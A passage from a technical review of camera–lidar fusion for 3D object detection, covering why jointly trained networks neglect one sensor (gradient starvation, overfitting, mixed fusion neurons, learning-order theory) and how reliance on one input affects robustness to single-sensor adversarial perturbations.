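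The gap between camera and lidar also depends on direction. Within 45° of straight ahead, the share of objects the camera finds is 7 percentage points below lidar's. In the corresponding sector behind the car, the gap is 20 points, probably because the rear camera in nuScenes has a wider lens, which spreads the same number of pixels over a larger view.

No single variable accounts for these patterns. Cao and colleagues trained a model to predict an object's label from its attributes, and the combination of distance and lidar point count affected the predictions more than viewing direction alone. The model was worst at recognising camera-only objects. Their rule to trust the camera for cones and pedestrians with fewer than five lidar points was right in only 54–67% of cases, so it is better to favour the camera slightly in those cases than to switch to it entirely.

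### A reliability map for fusion

Cao and colleagues turned these results into a map that a fusion detector can use. An object's class is unknown before detection, so the map relies on three quantities available in advance for every cell of the bird's-eye view: distance, direction and local lidar point density. It uses these to estimate the share of objects in each cell that each sensor would find, S_C for the camera and S_L for lidar.

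A small added layer computes a score for each sensor from its features and adds λ log S, where λ is a learned number. It then converts the two scores into weights that sum to 1 and multiplies each sensor's features by its weight. If the feature scores are equal, with S_L = 0.8, S_C = 0.4 and λ = 1, lidar gets a weight of 0.67 and the camera gets 0.33. Raising λ to 2 changes the weights to 0.8 and 0.2.

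They added the layer to four trained detectors, kept the encoders frozen and retrained the fusion stage, which contains less than 4% of the weights. On nuScenes, mAP rose by 1.3 points for TransFusion, 1.1 for BEVFusion and 0.4 for FUTR3D. The gain of 0.1 for GAFusion was not statistically significant. Retraining BEVFusion's fusion stage without the map raised its mAP by 0.3 points, so the map accounts for about 0.8 points of its 1.1-point gain. A random map lowered mAP by 0.2 points.

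The gains show that at least some detectors weigh their sensors poorly in some places. They don't measure how much a detector loses from a badly trained camera encoder, because the encoders stayed frozen. The map also describes reliability on clean data. Since it uses point density from the lidar scan, an attacker who adds or removes points might change both the lidar features and the weight given to them.

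The labels depend on the pair of detectors that produced them. With FCOS3D, a much weaker camera detector, the camera-only share falls from 13.7% to 6.4% for pedestrians and from 5.3% to 2.6% for cars. The order of the classes stays the same, and pedestrians also have a higher camera-only share than cars on KITTI and Waymo. But a weak camera detector makes heavy reliance on lidar look more justified than it is. Cao and colleagues attribute TransFusion's larger gain to its less adaptive fusion, but the choice of detectors may also have contributed, because TransFusion's lidar-only version was used to make the labels and the map may therefore fit TransFusion best.

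## Why a shared training error starves the slower input

When a fusion network relies on a sensor more than the sensor's accuracy justifies, the cause is its training or design, and the best-understood cause is the shared loss. Once one encoder predicts a training example correctly, the error on that example nearly disappears, so the other encoder learns almost nothing from it.

### One error signal for two branches

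Consider a detector that decides whether a patch of road contains a car. Its lidar branch produces a score a and its camera branch a score b. The network converts their sum into a probability with the logistic function,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b)).

The label y is 1 if there is a car and 0 if there isn't. For both labels, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the sum is p − y. Because the network adds the scores, each branch receives this same derivative:

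∂L/∂a = ∂L/∂b = p − y.

Suppose the patch contains a car, and the lidar branch scores 4 while the camera branch scores 0. Then p is 0.982 and both branches receive a signal of −0.018. A camera branch trained alone, also scoring 0, would have p = 0.5 and receive −0.5, which is about 28 times as strong. Its signal would weaken to −0.018 only after its own score had reached 4, whereas the camera branch in the joint network receives a signal that weak before it has learned anything.

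With the camera's score at 0, the signal depends on lidar's score as follows:

| Lidar's score for a real car | Size of the shared signal | Relative to a camera trained alone |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.982 | 1.96 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 1.76 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.04 |

Both branches receive the same weak signal from the shared error, so one falls behind only if it also learns more slowly. The greedy learner hypothesis starts from this difference in speed. Suppose each branch has a single weight, initially zero, that multiplies a fixed feature of size 3 for lidar and 1 for the camera. Each update to a weight is proportional to its feature, and the score is the weight times the feature, so lidar's score grows 3² = 9 times as fast. When lidar's score reaches 4, the camera's is 0.44. A camera branch trained alone for the same time would have reached about 2.

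Something similar happens when the network predicts an object's size or position. With a squared-error loss, the shared signal is proportional to the remaining error, a + b − y, which is zero once lidar alone predicts the right value.

### Several classes and deeper fusion

*Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation* (Peng, Wei and colleagues, 2022) derives the same result for any number of classes. Its network joins the two encoders' features end to end and passes them to a linear classifier. The classifier's weights split into one block per modality, so each class's score is again a sum of two parts. Both parts receive the same training error, which is the probability the network assigns to that class, minus 1 if the class is correct. *BalanceBenchmark* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) extends the derivation to any number of modalities.

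Suppose a network has three classes, car, pedestrian and bicycle, and its lidar branch scores a car at 4, 0 and 0. If the camera branch scores all three classes at 0, it receives signals of −0.035, 0.018 and 0.018. Trained alone, it would receive −0.667, 0.333 and 0.333, about 19 times as much.

Suppose lidar can rule out a car but can't distinguish a pedestrian from a bicycle, so it gives a pedestrian scores of 0 for car, 4 for pedestrian and 4 for bicycle. The signals become 0.009, −0.505 and 0.495. The camera branch gets strong training in telling pedestrians from bicycles and almost none in telling either from a car. It may learn to resolve lidar's ambiguities without learning to recognise objects by itself.

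The two signals are exactly equal only if the network adds the branches' scores. When fusion layers follow the encoders, as in BEVFusion, each encoder's gradient is a product of three factors described by Vo and colleagues. The first, the derivative of the loss with respect to the fusion output, is the same for all encoders. The other two are the effect of the encoder's features on that output and the effect of its weights on those features. Fusion layers that give camera features small weights therefore weaken the camera's signal further, while large weights can partly make up for a small shared error.

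Vo and colleagues argue that this is why amplifying the weaker encoder's gradient often fails. In the car example, doubling the signal raises it from 0.018 to 0.036, still far below 0.5. It also doubles the signal on examples lidar gets wrong, so the balance between the two kinds of example stays the same.

### Where the slower branch still learns

The camera branch gets a stronger training signal than it would alone whenever lidar gives the wrong answer, as the top rows of the table show. The amount it learns therefore depends on how many training examples the faster lidar branch fails to solve.

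*Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes this effect for features of any kind, including features within one image. The paper trained a small network to separate two classes of points on a plane. When the horizontal coordinate alone couldn't quite separate the classes, the network used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly, just enough for the horizontal coordinate to separate them, the network ignored the vertical one. Longer training, dropout and a different optimiser didn't change this. Replacing the usual weight penalty with a penalty on the size of the output scores did, because it kept the dominant feature's score from growing so large. For a simplified network with two interacting features, the paper also proves that strengthening one feature can reduce the trained network's response to the other.

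An earlier paper, *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), introduced the term "gradient starvation". It considers a class in which every example contains one feature and only some contain a second. Both features identify the class perfectly, yet the trained network isn't confident about an example that contains only the second. A camera cue that nearly always appears with a clear lidar cue is like this second feature.

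A shared loss does not always starve the slower input completely. The image branch of the camera–lidar detector *EPNet* (2020) had no loss of its own but still learned to separate objects from the background, and adding the module that feeds image features into the lidar branch raised mAP by 1.73 points on KITTI. On nuScenes, Cao, Jaber and colleagues' lidar detector found about 81% of the objects that their camera detector found. As a rough estimate, if the overlap were similar during training, a camera branch would lose most of its signal on four-fifths of the objects it could learn to detect and keep it on the rest.

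That estimate is probably too generous, because it comes from scenes the detectors hadn't trained on. The loss uses training examples, and a network can get those right by memorising them. An input that carries little information that generalises may therefore still remove the error signal the other encoder needs.

### Overfitting at different rates

Wang and colleagues explained the failure of joint training mainly by such memorisation. They trained networks on Kinetics, a collection of about 260,000 video clips in 400 classes of human action, using colour frames (RGB), sound and optical flow, which records motion between frames. Accuracy in per cent was:

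| Input | Training clips | Validation clips |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 85.9 | 19.7 |
| RGB | 90.0 | 72.6 |
| Optical flow | 75.1 | 62.1 |
| Sound + RGB | 95.6 | 71.4 |
| RGB + optical flow | 91.9 | 71.3 |
| Sound + optical flow | 83.2 | 58.3 |
| All three | 96.5 | 70.0 |

The sound network learned the training clips almost as well as the RGB network, but little of what it learned applied to new clips. Every joint network did worse on new clips than the best network trained on just one of its inputs, although three of the four joint networks fitted the training clips better. On a set of sports videos, adding sound to RGB also raised training accuracy, from 77.6% to 84.2%, but lowered validation accuracy from 62.7% to 60.2%.

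The joint networks were also larger, which encourages overfitting, but the usual remedies helped little. Randomly dropping features during training (dropout), or merging the modalities earlier with 37% fewer weights, brought the sound–RGB network only 0.2 to 0.3 points above RGB alone. Wang and colleagues concluded that a single training schedule doesn't suit modalities that overfit and generalise at different rates.

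To measure the difference they defined the overfitting-to-generalization ratio. Overfitting, O, is the validation loss minus the training loss. Between two points in training,

OGR = |ΔO / ΔG|,

where ΔO is the change in overfitting and ΔG is the fall in validation loss. Suppose the training loss falls from 2.0 to 1.0 and the validation loss from 2.2 to 1.8. Overfitting rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and the validation loss falls by 0.4, so the ratio is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. A low ratio isn't enough to identify a good network, since one that has barely begun training has hardly overfitted either. Wang and colleagues therefore minimise the ratio for each small step of training and not for the whole run.

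Gradient-Blending adds a classifier to each encoder, keeps the one on the combined features, and trains the network on a weighted sum of all the classifiers' losses. To set the weights, it first trains each part separately for a few epochs and measures overfitting and generalisation on held-out training data. Each weight is proportional to ΔG / (ΔO)², where ΔG is the gain in generalisation and ΔO is the increase in overfitting. If one input gains 1.0 in generalisation with 0.5 of overfitting, and another gains 0.2 with 1.0, their weights are in the ratio 20 to 1. The formula resembles the inverse-variance rule, with squared overfitting in place of variance, and it also assumes that the inputs' errors are uncorrelated.

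For sound and RGB on Kinetics, Gradient-Blending gave the RGB loss a weight of 0.63, the sound loss 0.01 and the joint loss 0.36. Validation accuracy was 72.6% for RGB alone, 74.7% with these fixed weights and 75.8% when the method recalculated the weights during training. Gradient-Blending also beat the best single input for the other three combinations on Kinetics, but on the sports videos it gained only 0.1 percentage points over RGB.

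Wang and colleagues ran a control experiment that helps separate overfitting from starvation. They gave all the losses equal weight, so each encoder had a full error signal of its own and starvation could no longer explain poor performance. Accuracy on Kinetics still fell to 70.8%, lower than with ordinary joint training, but accuracy on the sports videos rose from 60.2% to 62.1%. More training for a neglected encoder evidently helps only if what it learns carries over to new data.

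Later work found the problem even in joint networks that outperform single-input ones. On VGGSound, a large collection of videos with sound, Peng and colleagues' joint network beat both single-input networks, but its encoders were weaker than encoders trained alone. The overfitting explanation has also changed. *Modality-Aware SAM* (2025) distinguishes overfitting in the encoders from overfitting in the shared layers that combine them. *MER-DG* (2026) argues that encoders can overfit to combinations of features that happen to occur together in the training data. These features work only in combination, and the encoder loses features that would have been useful alone in a new setting. This could matter for driving, where a detector may be used in a city or with a sensor mounting that its training data didn't include.

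### Fusion neurons that mix modalities

*A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (Chaudhuri, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) attributes the problem to the fusion layers. A neuron there may be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated features. Suppose one neuron carries a useful lidar feature, a useful camera feature, and camera noise that cancels the camera feature. Giving the camera more weight amplifies the noise as well as the useful feature, so the loss doesn't fall. Blocking the neuron would also remove the lidar feature. Training then settles on a solution in which the camera contributes nothing.

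This would not happen if neurons handled the features separately, but Chaudhuri and colleagues argue that gradient descent tends not to find such solutions. It favours low-rank weight matrices, so a layer's output varies in only a few independent directions. Features from different modalities then have to share directions, even if the layer has room to keep them apart.

Parts of Chaudhuri and colleagues' theory are weaker than their summary suggests. For encoders of equal size, their lower bound on the share of neurons that mix modalities simplifies to 1 − 1/m, where m is the number of modalities. The bound is 0.50 for two modalities and 0.80 for five, so it levels off, whereas the summary describes the share as growing quadratically with m. The theorem linking mixed neurons to low rank also assumes that every feature carries the same amount of unique information about the answer. They leave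 unequal features largely to future work, although unequal sensors are the usual case in driving.

Their main experiments used hospital records with six kinds of input, including clinical notes, laboratory values and medications. They increased the weight, β, on the modality that the network would otherwise ignore and measured the rank of the combined representation. The rank fell sharply near β = 4, to below that of an encoder trained alone. In another test, with a contrastive training method that pulls matching inputs towards similar features, the rank fell from 1,877 at β = 0 to 872 at β = 8, compared with 1,255 for the single encoder. Forcing the network to use the neglected input compressed the representation, as the theory predicts.

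They also tried two ways of separating the mixed features. Knowledge distillation trains the neglected encoder to imitate the dominant encoder's features. Explicit basis reallocation trains the encoders to produce features whose modality a small extra network can't identify. With reallocation, the rank in the contrastive test fell only to 1,588. In the strongest of the existing models they modified, the score for predicting patients' deaths (area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.920 to 0.935 with distillation and 0.938 with reallocation.

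Starvation explains the gain from distillation equally well, because distillation gives the neglected encoder a training signal that doesn't pass through the shared error. Reallocation is better evidence for mixing, since its extra loss contains no information about the correct answer. But reallocation also adds layers to each encoder and makes the modalities' features more alike, and either change might explain some of the improvement.

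A more direct measurement is hard to interpret. Chaudhuri and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which modality a network's weights came from, then applied it to the fusion layers of a two-modality network. They interpreted its high cross-entropy of 5.66 as a sign that it was splitting its probability between the modalities, but an even split between two gives only 0.69. If 5.66 is an average per prediction, the classifier must often have been confidently wrong, perhaps because fusion weights differ from the single-modality weights it was trained on.

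Mixing can also make a dominant input hard to use alone. *Mitigating Strong-Modality Collapse in Multimodal Learning via Inverted Asymmetric Fusion* (2026) studied networks in which each modality's features draw on the other's through attention. In seven settings, the dominant modality's pathway was on average 11.6 points less accurate than a network trained on that modality alone. Some of the drop may come from the final classifier, which had never trained on a single pathway, so the drop doesn't prove that the features were worse.

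### Telling the explanations apart

*MILES* (2025) still lists several possible causes: learning speed, differences in generalisation, and how well each modality happens to suit the network's random starting weights. These causes can operate at once, but they lead to different predictions.

If the shared error is the cause, an undertrained camera branch should perform worst on the kinds of object that were easy for lidar during training, and comparatively well on those lidar got wrong. This pattern should appear even with very large training sets and wide fusion layers. Making lidar less accurate during training should improve the camera encoder. Neither of the other explanations predicts this link between the camera branch's weaknesses and lidar's strengths.

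If overfitting is the cause, more varied training data should narrow the gap between joint and single-input networks. Overfitting is also the only one of the three explanations that could justify training a weak input less, as Gradient-Blending did with sound. Under the mixing explanation, neglect should depend on the fusion layers and on noise in the neglected input, and it can persist even when the encoder is good. Language models show a fault of this general kind when they fail to use a speaker's identity that a simple classifier can read from their last layer. Encoder starvation can't explain such neglect, because the encoder has already supplied the information.

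To test this in a camera–lidar detector, one could train the two encoders separately, freeze them and then train only the fusion layers. The shared error could no longer affect the encoders, so any remaining neglect of the camera would have to arise in the fusion layers. Comparing training and validation results for fusion layers of different widths would help distinguish overfitting from mixing as the cause.

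Most published remedies change several things at once, so it's harder to separate the causes as cleanly. *Fusion4CA*, for instance, gives the camera branch of BEVFusion its own loss because lidar dominance leaves that branch with too little guidance. This loss directly addresses starvation, but the detector also has three other additions, including a module that aligns image features with 3D geometry, so we can't tell from its overall accuracy how much the camera had been starved.

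## Which input is learned first, and whether the other catches up

Two theoretical results cover joint training from start to finish in networks simple enough to analyse exactly. *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks* shows that networks with no nonlinearities first learn the input that is more correlated with the answer, then learn the other after a delay. Huang and colleagues prove that, in a network with a nonlinearity, which input is learned first depends partly on chance, and the other may never catch up. The results differ mostly because the analyses make different assumptions about the data and the starting weights.

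### The unimodal phase

In its simplest form, a two-layer linear network with late fusion computes

ŷ = a₂a₁x_A + b₂b₁x_B,

where x_A and x_B are the two inputs. Training starts from small random weights and minimises the squared error. The gradient for a₁ is proportional to a₂ and vice versa, so each branch learns slowly while its weights are small and faster as they grow.

Suppose the network has fitted A as well as A alone allows, while b₁ and b₂ are still zero. Every gradient is then zero, because A's weights can't improve and each of B's gradients is multiplied by the other B weight. This point is a saddle, since the loss would fall if b₁ and b₂ moved away from zero together. A real run passes near the saddle, and its loss stays almost flat while B's tiny weights grow. This plateau is the unimodal phase.

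Early fusion has no such saddle because both inputs feed the same hidden units. The second-layer weights that grow while the network learns A also carry B's signal, so the network learns both inputs at almost the same time.

A late-fusion network first learns the input more correlated with the answer. Correlation here means the average product of input and answer, which depends on the input's scale. For example, if y = x_A + 4x_B, and the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 9 for A and 1 for B, their correlations with y are 1 × 9 = 9 and 4 × 1 = 4, so the network learns A first. But A contributes 1² × 9 = 9 to the variance of y, while B contributes 4² × 1 = 16. Learning A reduces the mean squared error from 25 to 16, where it stays until the network learns B. Learning B first would have reduced it to 9. The paper calls learning the less useful input first a superficial modality preference.

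A change of units can reverse the preference. Dividing A by 3 gives it a variance of 1 and a weight of 3. The correlations are now 3 and 4, so the network learns B first, although both inputs carry the same information as before. Scaling both inputs to the same variance removes the superficial preference when each is a single number. Equal scaling isn't enough for images and point clouds, because they have many components that vary together.

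### How long the phase lasts

Let s_A and s_B be the two inputs' correlations with the answer. A branch that starts with weights of size u₀ grows exponentially, and the network learns A at a time t_A proportional to ln(1/u₀) / s_A. From then on, B can learn only from the error that A leaves. Its growth rate changes from s_B to

r = s_B − s_A·c / v_A,

where c is the covariance between the inputs and v_A is A's variance. For positive r, the ratio of the two learning times is

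t_B / t_A = 1 + (s_A − s_B) / r.

Without correlation between the inputs, r equals s_B and the ratio is s_A / s_B, or 2.25 in the example. Correlated inputs give different results for the same task:

| Correlation between A and B | s_A | s_B | r | Weight on A during the phase | t_B / t_A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.00 | 0.33 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 9.0 | 4.0 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 15.0 | 5.5 | 3.00 | 1.67 | 4.2 |
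| 0.9 | 19.8 | 6.7 | 0.76 | 2.20 | 18.2 |

A positive correlation lengthens the phase by widening the gap between s_A and s_B and by leaving less error from which the network can learn B. In the top row, the gap narrows, so the phase is short. If the inputs are perfectly correlated, r is zero and the network never learns B.

A's correct weight is 1 in every row, but during the phase the network sets it too high or too low. The network misattributes part of B's contribution to A because the two vary together. The weight returns to 1 once the network learns B. A detector whose training stopped during the phase would keep the error. It would use lidar evidence as a stand-in for camera evidence, and its predictions would suffer wherever the usual relation between the two did not hold.

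In a network of L layers, the delay in learning B also depends on L_f, the layer after which the branches merge. With late fusion (L_f = L), the time ratio above holds at any network depth, because extra layers slow both inputs by the same factor. With earlier fusion, learning A also trains the shared layers, so only B's own layers remain to be trained. When each branch has more than two layers of its own, the extra wait for B, as a fraction of t_A, is proportional to u₀^(L − L_f). Halving the starting weights therefore halves that fraction if the branches merge one layer before the output, and quarters it if they merge two layers before.

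The theory therefore predicts that imbalance will be worst in detectors with deep separate encoders and few shared layers. The analysis leaves out the work of aligning camera and lidar data, so it doesn't show that engineers should merge the two in raw form.

### When the delay becomes permanent

With plenty of data, the unimodal phase only slows the linear network's training. When there are fewer training examples than input dimensions, the network begins to overfit A during the plateau. Training loss stays flat while the error on new data rises.

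Engineers often stop training when the error on held-out data is lowest. Here the error is lowest just after the network has learned A and before it has learned B, so early stopping makes the imbalance permanent. If training continues until the network learns B, the network has more time to overfit to A and can end up doing worse on new data than one trained on a single input. An early-fusion network avoids this problem because it learns both inputs before it has overfitted much.

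Briefly disrupting one input early in training can also have a permanent effect. In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) gave two pathways the same input, so that either could learn any feature. Blocking one pathway for the first 15 of 1,000 epochs caused the other to learn more of the features, and this effect was larger in deeper networks. Blocking it for epochs 100 to 115 made almost no difference. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) also found lasting damage from early interference in deep linear networks but not in shallow ones.

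In another experiment, Kleinman and colleagues blocked one pathway for the first 200 epochs and permanently removed one feature from the other pathway's input. Once unblocked, the first pathway learned only the removed feature. If camera–lidar training works similarly, a camera encoder that falls behind will learn only what lidar can't supply, leaving little redundancy between the sensors.

### The modality competition theorem

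Huang and colleagues consider a task of classifying inputs into K classes, where each class has one characteristic feature in each modality. Every input mixes a few of these features with noise. In a "sufficient" input, the true class's feature is the strongest. In an "insufficient" input, it is weak enough for other classes' features to outweigh it. Each modality's inputs are insufficient with a small probability μ, which can differ between modalities.

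Each encoder has m neurons per class, and the network adds up their outputs from both modalities to get the class's score. The neurons use a smoothed version of the common ReLU function:

- σ(x) = 0 when x ≤ 0
- σ(x) = x^q / (qβ^(q−1)) when 0 ≤ x ≤ β
- σ(x) = x − β(1 − 1/q) when x ≥ β

Here q is a whole number of at least 3 and β is a small threshold. An ordinary ReLU has the same slope everywhere above zero. The smoothed one is nearly flat just above zero, so a neuron that barely responds to a feature also barely learns it.

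When such a network is trained on one modality, it fits all its training examples and fails on new data only when the input is insufficient, so its test error is about μ. Joint training also fits every training example, but for each class only one modality's encoder learns the feature, while the other stays close to its random starting point. Which modality is learned can differ from class to class, and either can be left unlearned, even if its signal is much stronger.

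An encoder that loses has a test error of at least 1/K when tested alone, where K is the number of classes. Huang and colleagues describe this as almost random guessing, but random guessing has an error of 1 − 1/K. With 100 classes, the theorem guarantees an error of at least 1%, while guessing gives 99%. The bound is still informative because an encoder trained alone has an error well below 1/K in their setting.

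The joint network's test error is approximately

p₁μ₁ + p₂μ₂,

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that each modality wins. Suppose the first modality is insufficient for 2% of inputs and wins 70% of the time, and the second is insufficient for 10% and wins 30% of the time. The joint network's error is then 4.4%, worse than the 2% that the first modality achieves alone. A network that had learned both could have used one modality wherever the other was insufficient.

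Huang and colleagues checked the theory against a product-classification network trained on about 600,000 items, each with a photograph and a title. One six-layer transformer processed the image, another processed the text, and the network added their outputs. The combined network did worse than the best single-input network. When tested separately, both of its encoders did worse than encoders trained alone, and the image encoder's accuracy fell to zero for some classes, such as "fabric" and "business".

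That fits the prediction that neglect occurs class by class, but only repeated runs from different starting weights could show whether chance determined which input was neglected in each class. The experiment also used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight, while the theorem assumes plain gradient descent.

### What decides the winner

Chance plays a different role in the two theories because the weights grow differently in each. In the two-layer linear network, a branch grows at a speed proportional to its size. If two branches with equally informative inputs start with weights of 0.010 and 0.011, the larger one reaches 1 about 2% sooner, and its weights are still only 10% larger than the other's at that point. A small difference in the data can put the other branch ahead.

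In Huang and colleagues' network with q = 3, each branch grows at a speed proportional to the square of its size. From the same starting points, with one branch 10% ahead, the other is still at about 0.10 when the leader reaches 1.

Data still matter in their theorem. The winner for each class is the modality with the larger product of two factors: how well its best neuron happens to match the feature at the start, and its signal strength raised to the power q/(q − 2). With q = 3, the power is 3, so a signal twice as strong can overcome an eightfold disadvantage in starting weights. With q = 4, it can overcome only a fourfold one. The outcome therefore usually depends on the data when the inputs are very unequal and on chance when they are similar. Consistent with the role of chance, Wu and colleagues found imbalances in either direction when they fed both branches the same input in a control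 experiment.

Like the nonlinearity, a third layer in a linear network makes the growth speed proportional to the square of the weights' size, so the starting weights should matter more than they do with two layers. *Understanding Unimodal Bias* avoids the issue by assuming that both branches start at the same size. That assumption is reasonable for the total size of a wide layer, where random differences average out, but Huang and colleagues follow the single best neuron among a modest number, which varies more from run to run.

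Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, reach a compatible conclusion for a broader range of networks. In two-layer linear networks, including convolutional ones, the data determine which patterns grow first. In networks whose units are quadratic in their weights, including a simplified form of attention, the random initialisation determines which units grow first. They analyse units, not modalities, so the result applies to sensors only if different units serve different sensors.

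Some explanations attribute imbalance to signal quality instead. *Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) argues that text dominates images because text has a higher signal-to-noise ratio, which lets the text branch reduce the error sooner. But the gradients in the paper's derivation don't contain that ratio, so the link between the ratio and learning speed is an assumption. Multiplying an input and its noise by 3 leaves the ratio unchanged but makes a linear network learn that input faster.

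Whether the other input catches up depends largely on how much the two overlap. In the linear example, B's contribution remains in the error until the network learns it, so B eventually catches up. In Huang and colleagues' data, nearly every training example is sufficient in both modalities, and the shared error disappears once the network has learned one modality's feature. The network can memorise the rare insufficient examples, so they don't force it to learn the other modality's feature. The linear theory also predicts that the network never learns B if the inputs are perfectly correlated.

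### Pretraining, attention and staged training

Engineers often train an encoder on other data first, so many detectors don't start from the small random weights that both theories assume. Huang and colleagues explicitly exclude pretrained encoders from their analysis. *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to encoders that are trained separately before joint training. The product of starting match and signal strength still decides which input wins, but pretraining now sets the starting match.

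Pretraining the stronger modality increases its lead. Pretraining the weaker one too little leaves the order unchanged, and pretraining it too much reverses the order. Both encoders learn only in between, when the two products are nearly equal. Pretraining therefore does not guarantee balance, which may help explain why, as Tang and colleagues note, earlier work found no gain from it.

In one experiment on CREMA-D, a dataset of acted emotions, the audio encoder was trained alone for 5 epochs and the length of the image encoder's separate training was varied. Extending the image encoder's training from 1 epoch to 100 raised the joint network's final accuracy from 60.1% to 81.3%. Part of that gain may come from a better image encoder, regardless of any change in the competition between the two inputs.

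Their theoretical gain is also hard to judge. They prove that a balanced start reduces test error to the order of 1/K², and compare this with 1/K under competition. But in Huang and colleagues' theorem, 1/K bounds the error of one encoder tested alone. The joint network's error is the weighted average p₁μ₁ + p₂μ₂, which can be much smaller.

Both theories also assume that the branches are added with fixed rules, but an attention layer computes how much weight each modality gets for every input. *RollingQ* (2025) describes a feedback loop in such networks. The first attention weights depend mainly on random initialization, because neither encoder has learned anything useful yet. Once one modality's features become more informative, they receive more attention, which strengthens that encoder's gradient and improves its features further. Attention can therefore amplify an early lead even where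 simple addition would let the other input catch up.

Staged training deliberately changes the order in which inputs are learned, and equal progress isn't always the best aim. *Computational Thresholds in Multi-Modal Learning via the Spiked Matrix-Tensor Model* (2025) studies how to recover correlated signals from two noisy arrays, a matrix and a harder, higher-dimensional tensor. Minimising one joint error fails because the tensor interferes with recovery of the matrix. Recovering the matrix first and using it to guide the search in the tensor works at the lowest signal strength possible in the model. The easier input helps the harder one because their signals are correlated, though the same correlation prolongs the unimodal phase under joint training.

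*Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2026) found a similar kind of reuse in transformers that learn a task from examples in their input. Models trained on one modality kept the circuit that copies a label from earlier examples, and adding a second modality mainly refined the part of that circuit that matches labels. This resembles intermediate fusion in the linear theory, where the second input benefits from shared layers already trained on the first. The result is less encouraging for a camera–lidar detector, because the camera encoder still has to learn its own features before any shared circuit can use them.

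## Why reliance could create a single point of failure

The claim that over-reliance makes a fusion network easy to attack rests on three premises:

1. The network relies mainly on one modality.
2. An attacker can alter that modality's input.
3. The other modalities can't outvote it.

If all three premises are true, altering the dominant sensor is enough to make the network fail, which makes that sensor a single point of failure. But premise 1 matters less than it seems to, because some networks weight their inputs equally and still fail when an attacker alters one of them, while others rely heavily on one input that is hard to manipulate.

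### Reliance and access

Many jointly trained networks rely mainly on one modality, but this needs checking for each network. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, trained a joint network on Kinetics-Sounds, a set of video clips showing 31 human actions. The network classified 64.3% of clips correctly with both inputs, 48.0% without the images and 23.0% without the sound, so by this test it relied mainly on sound.

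Premise 2 depends on which sensors an attacker can reach. *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes the camera as the less expensive sensor to compromise. If a detector relies mainly on lidar, the sensor it depends on most may therefore not be the least expensive one to compromise.

An attacker who can substitute any reading, like the false lidar distance in the inverse-variance example, does damage in proportion to the sensor's weight. If the attacker can make only small changes, the damage also depends on how easily those changes fool the sensor's encoder.

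Yang, Wei and colleagues tested small changes to the inputs with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps while keeping the total change within a set size. With the same size limit for each input, attacking the sound reduced accuracy to 11.0%, while attacking the images reduced it only to 61.6%. Altered sound did more harm than missing sound because it supplied evidence for a wrong answer. Removing the images lowered accuracy by 16.3 points, but attacking them lowered it by only 2.7. The network used the images, but an attack of this size rarely made them misleading.

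### Can the clean sensors outvote the altered one?

Premise 3 is easier to test with three inputs than with two, because two inputs that disagree have no majority. In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) built car detectors for the KITTI driving dataset that used a camera image, a depth map from lidar and a depth map from stereo cameras. One design joined the three encoders' features. The other averaged the outputs of three separately trained networks, which amounts to an equal vote. Each attack altered only one input, by at most 16/256.

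Average precision for cars, in per cent, was:

| Input attacked | Joined features | Equal vote | Network trained without that input |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5 | 93.6 | – |
| Camera image | 14.3 | 12.6 | 90.4 |
| Lidar depth map | 1.6 | 3.2 | 93.2 |
| Stereo depth map | 3.6 | 3.1 | 92.8 |

The last column shows that any two clean inputs contained enough information to find the cars. The detectors failed anyway, so premise 3 was true of both designs.

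The equal-vote results also show that a single point of failure doesn't require a dominant modality. Averaging weighted the three inputs equally, and the encoders were trained separately, so none could hold back another's learning. Yet each input was still a single point of failure, because averaging doesn't limit how large one sensor's score can be. If two clean sensors each score a car at 3 and the altered one scores it at −10, the total is −4 and the detector misses the car. Han and colleagues address this weakness by limiting each sensor's influence.

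Results on other tasks were similar. On kitchen videos with images, motion and sound, accuracy at naming the action fell from 30.2% to 0.0% whichever input was attacked. Another network classified film reviews as positive or negative, a task where guessing would score 50%. Its accuracy fell from 79.8% to 56.9% with altered sound, 51.2% with altered video and 39.5% with one word replaced per sentence.

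Most of these attacks assumed full knowledge of the network, and all of them changed digital data rather than physical objects. But Yang, Lin and colleagues also succeeded with attacks computed on a single-input network, without knowing how the target combined its inputs or what the other inputs contained.

### A lower bound on the attack

Yang, Wei and colleagues derive how large a change to one input must be before it can alter the network's answer. Their network has two encoders, φ₁ and φ₂, whose features go into one linear classifier. The score for class k is

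h_k = W₁,k · φ₁(x₁) + W₂,k · φ₂(x₂) + b_k,

where W₁,k and W₂,k are the classifier's weights for that class and b_k is a constant. Let y be the correct class and j the closest rival. Three quantities describe each modality:

- The *unimodal margin*, ζ, is the distance of the modality's features from its own boundary between y and j. It equals (W_y − W_j) · φ(x) / ‖W_y − W_j‖, and is negative if the modality favours the rival.
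- The *integration factor*, c = ‖W_y − W_j‖, is how much a unit of margin counts in the final decision.
- The *Lipschitz constant*, τ, is the most that the margin can change for each unit of change in the input.

The correct class's lead over its rival is then

h_y − h_j = c₁ζ₁ + c₂ζ₂ + β,

where β = b_y − b_j is the bias. An attacker has to reduce this lead to zero. A change of size d to the first input can move its margin by at most τ₁d, and so can reduce the lead by at most c₁τ₁d. An attack on the first input alone therefore needs

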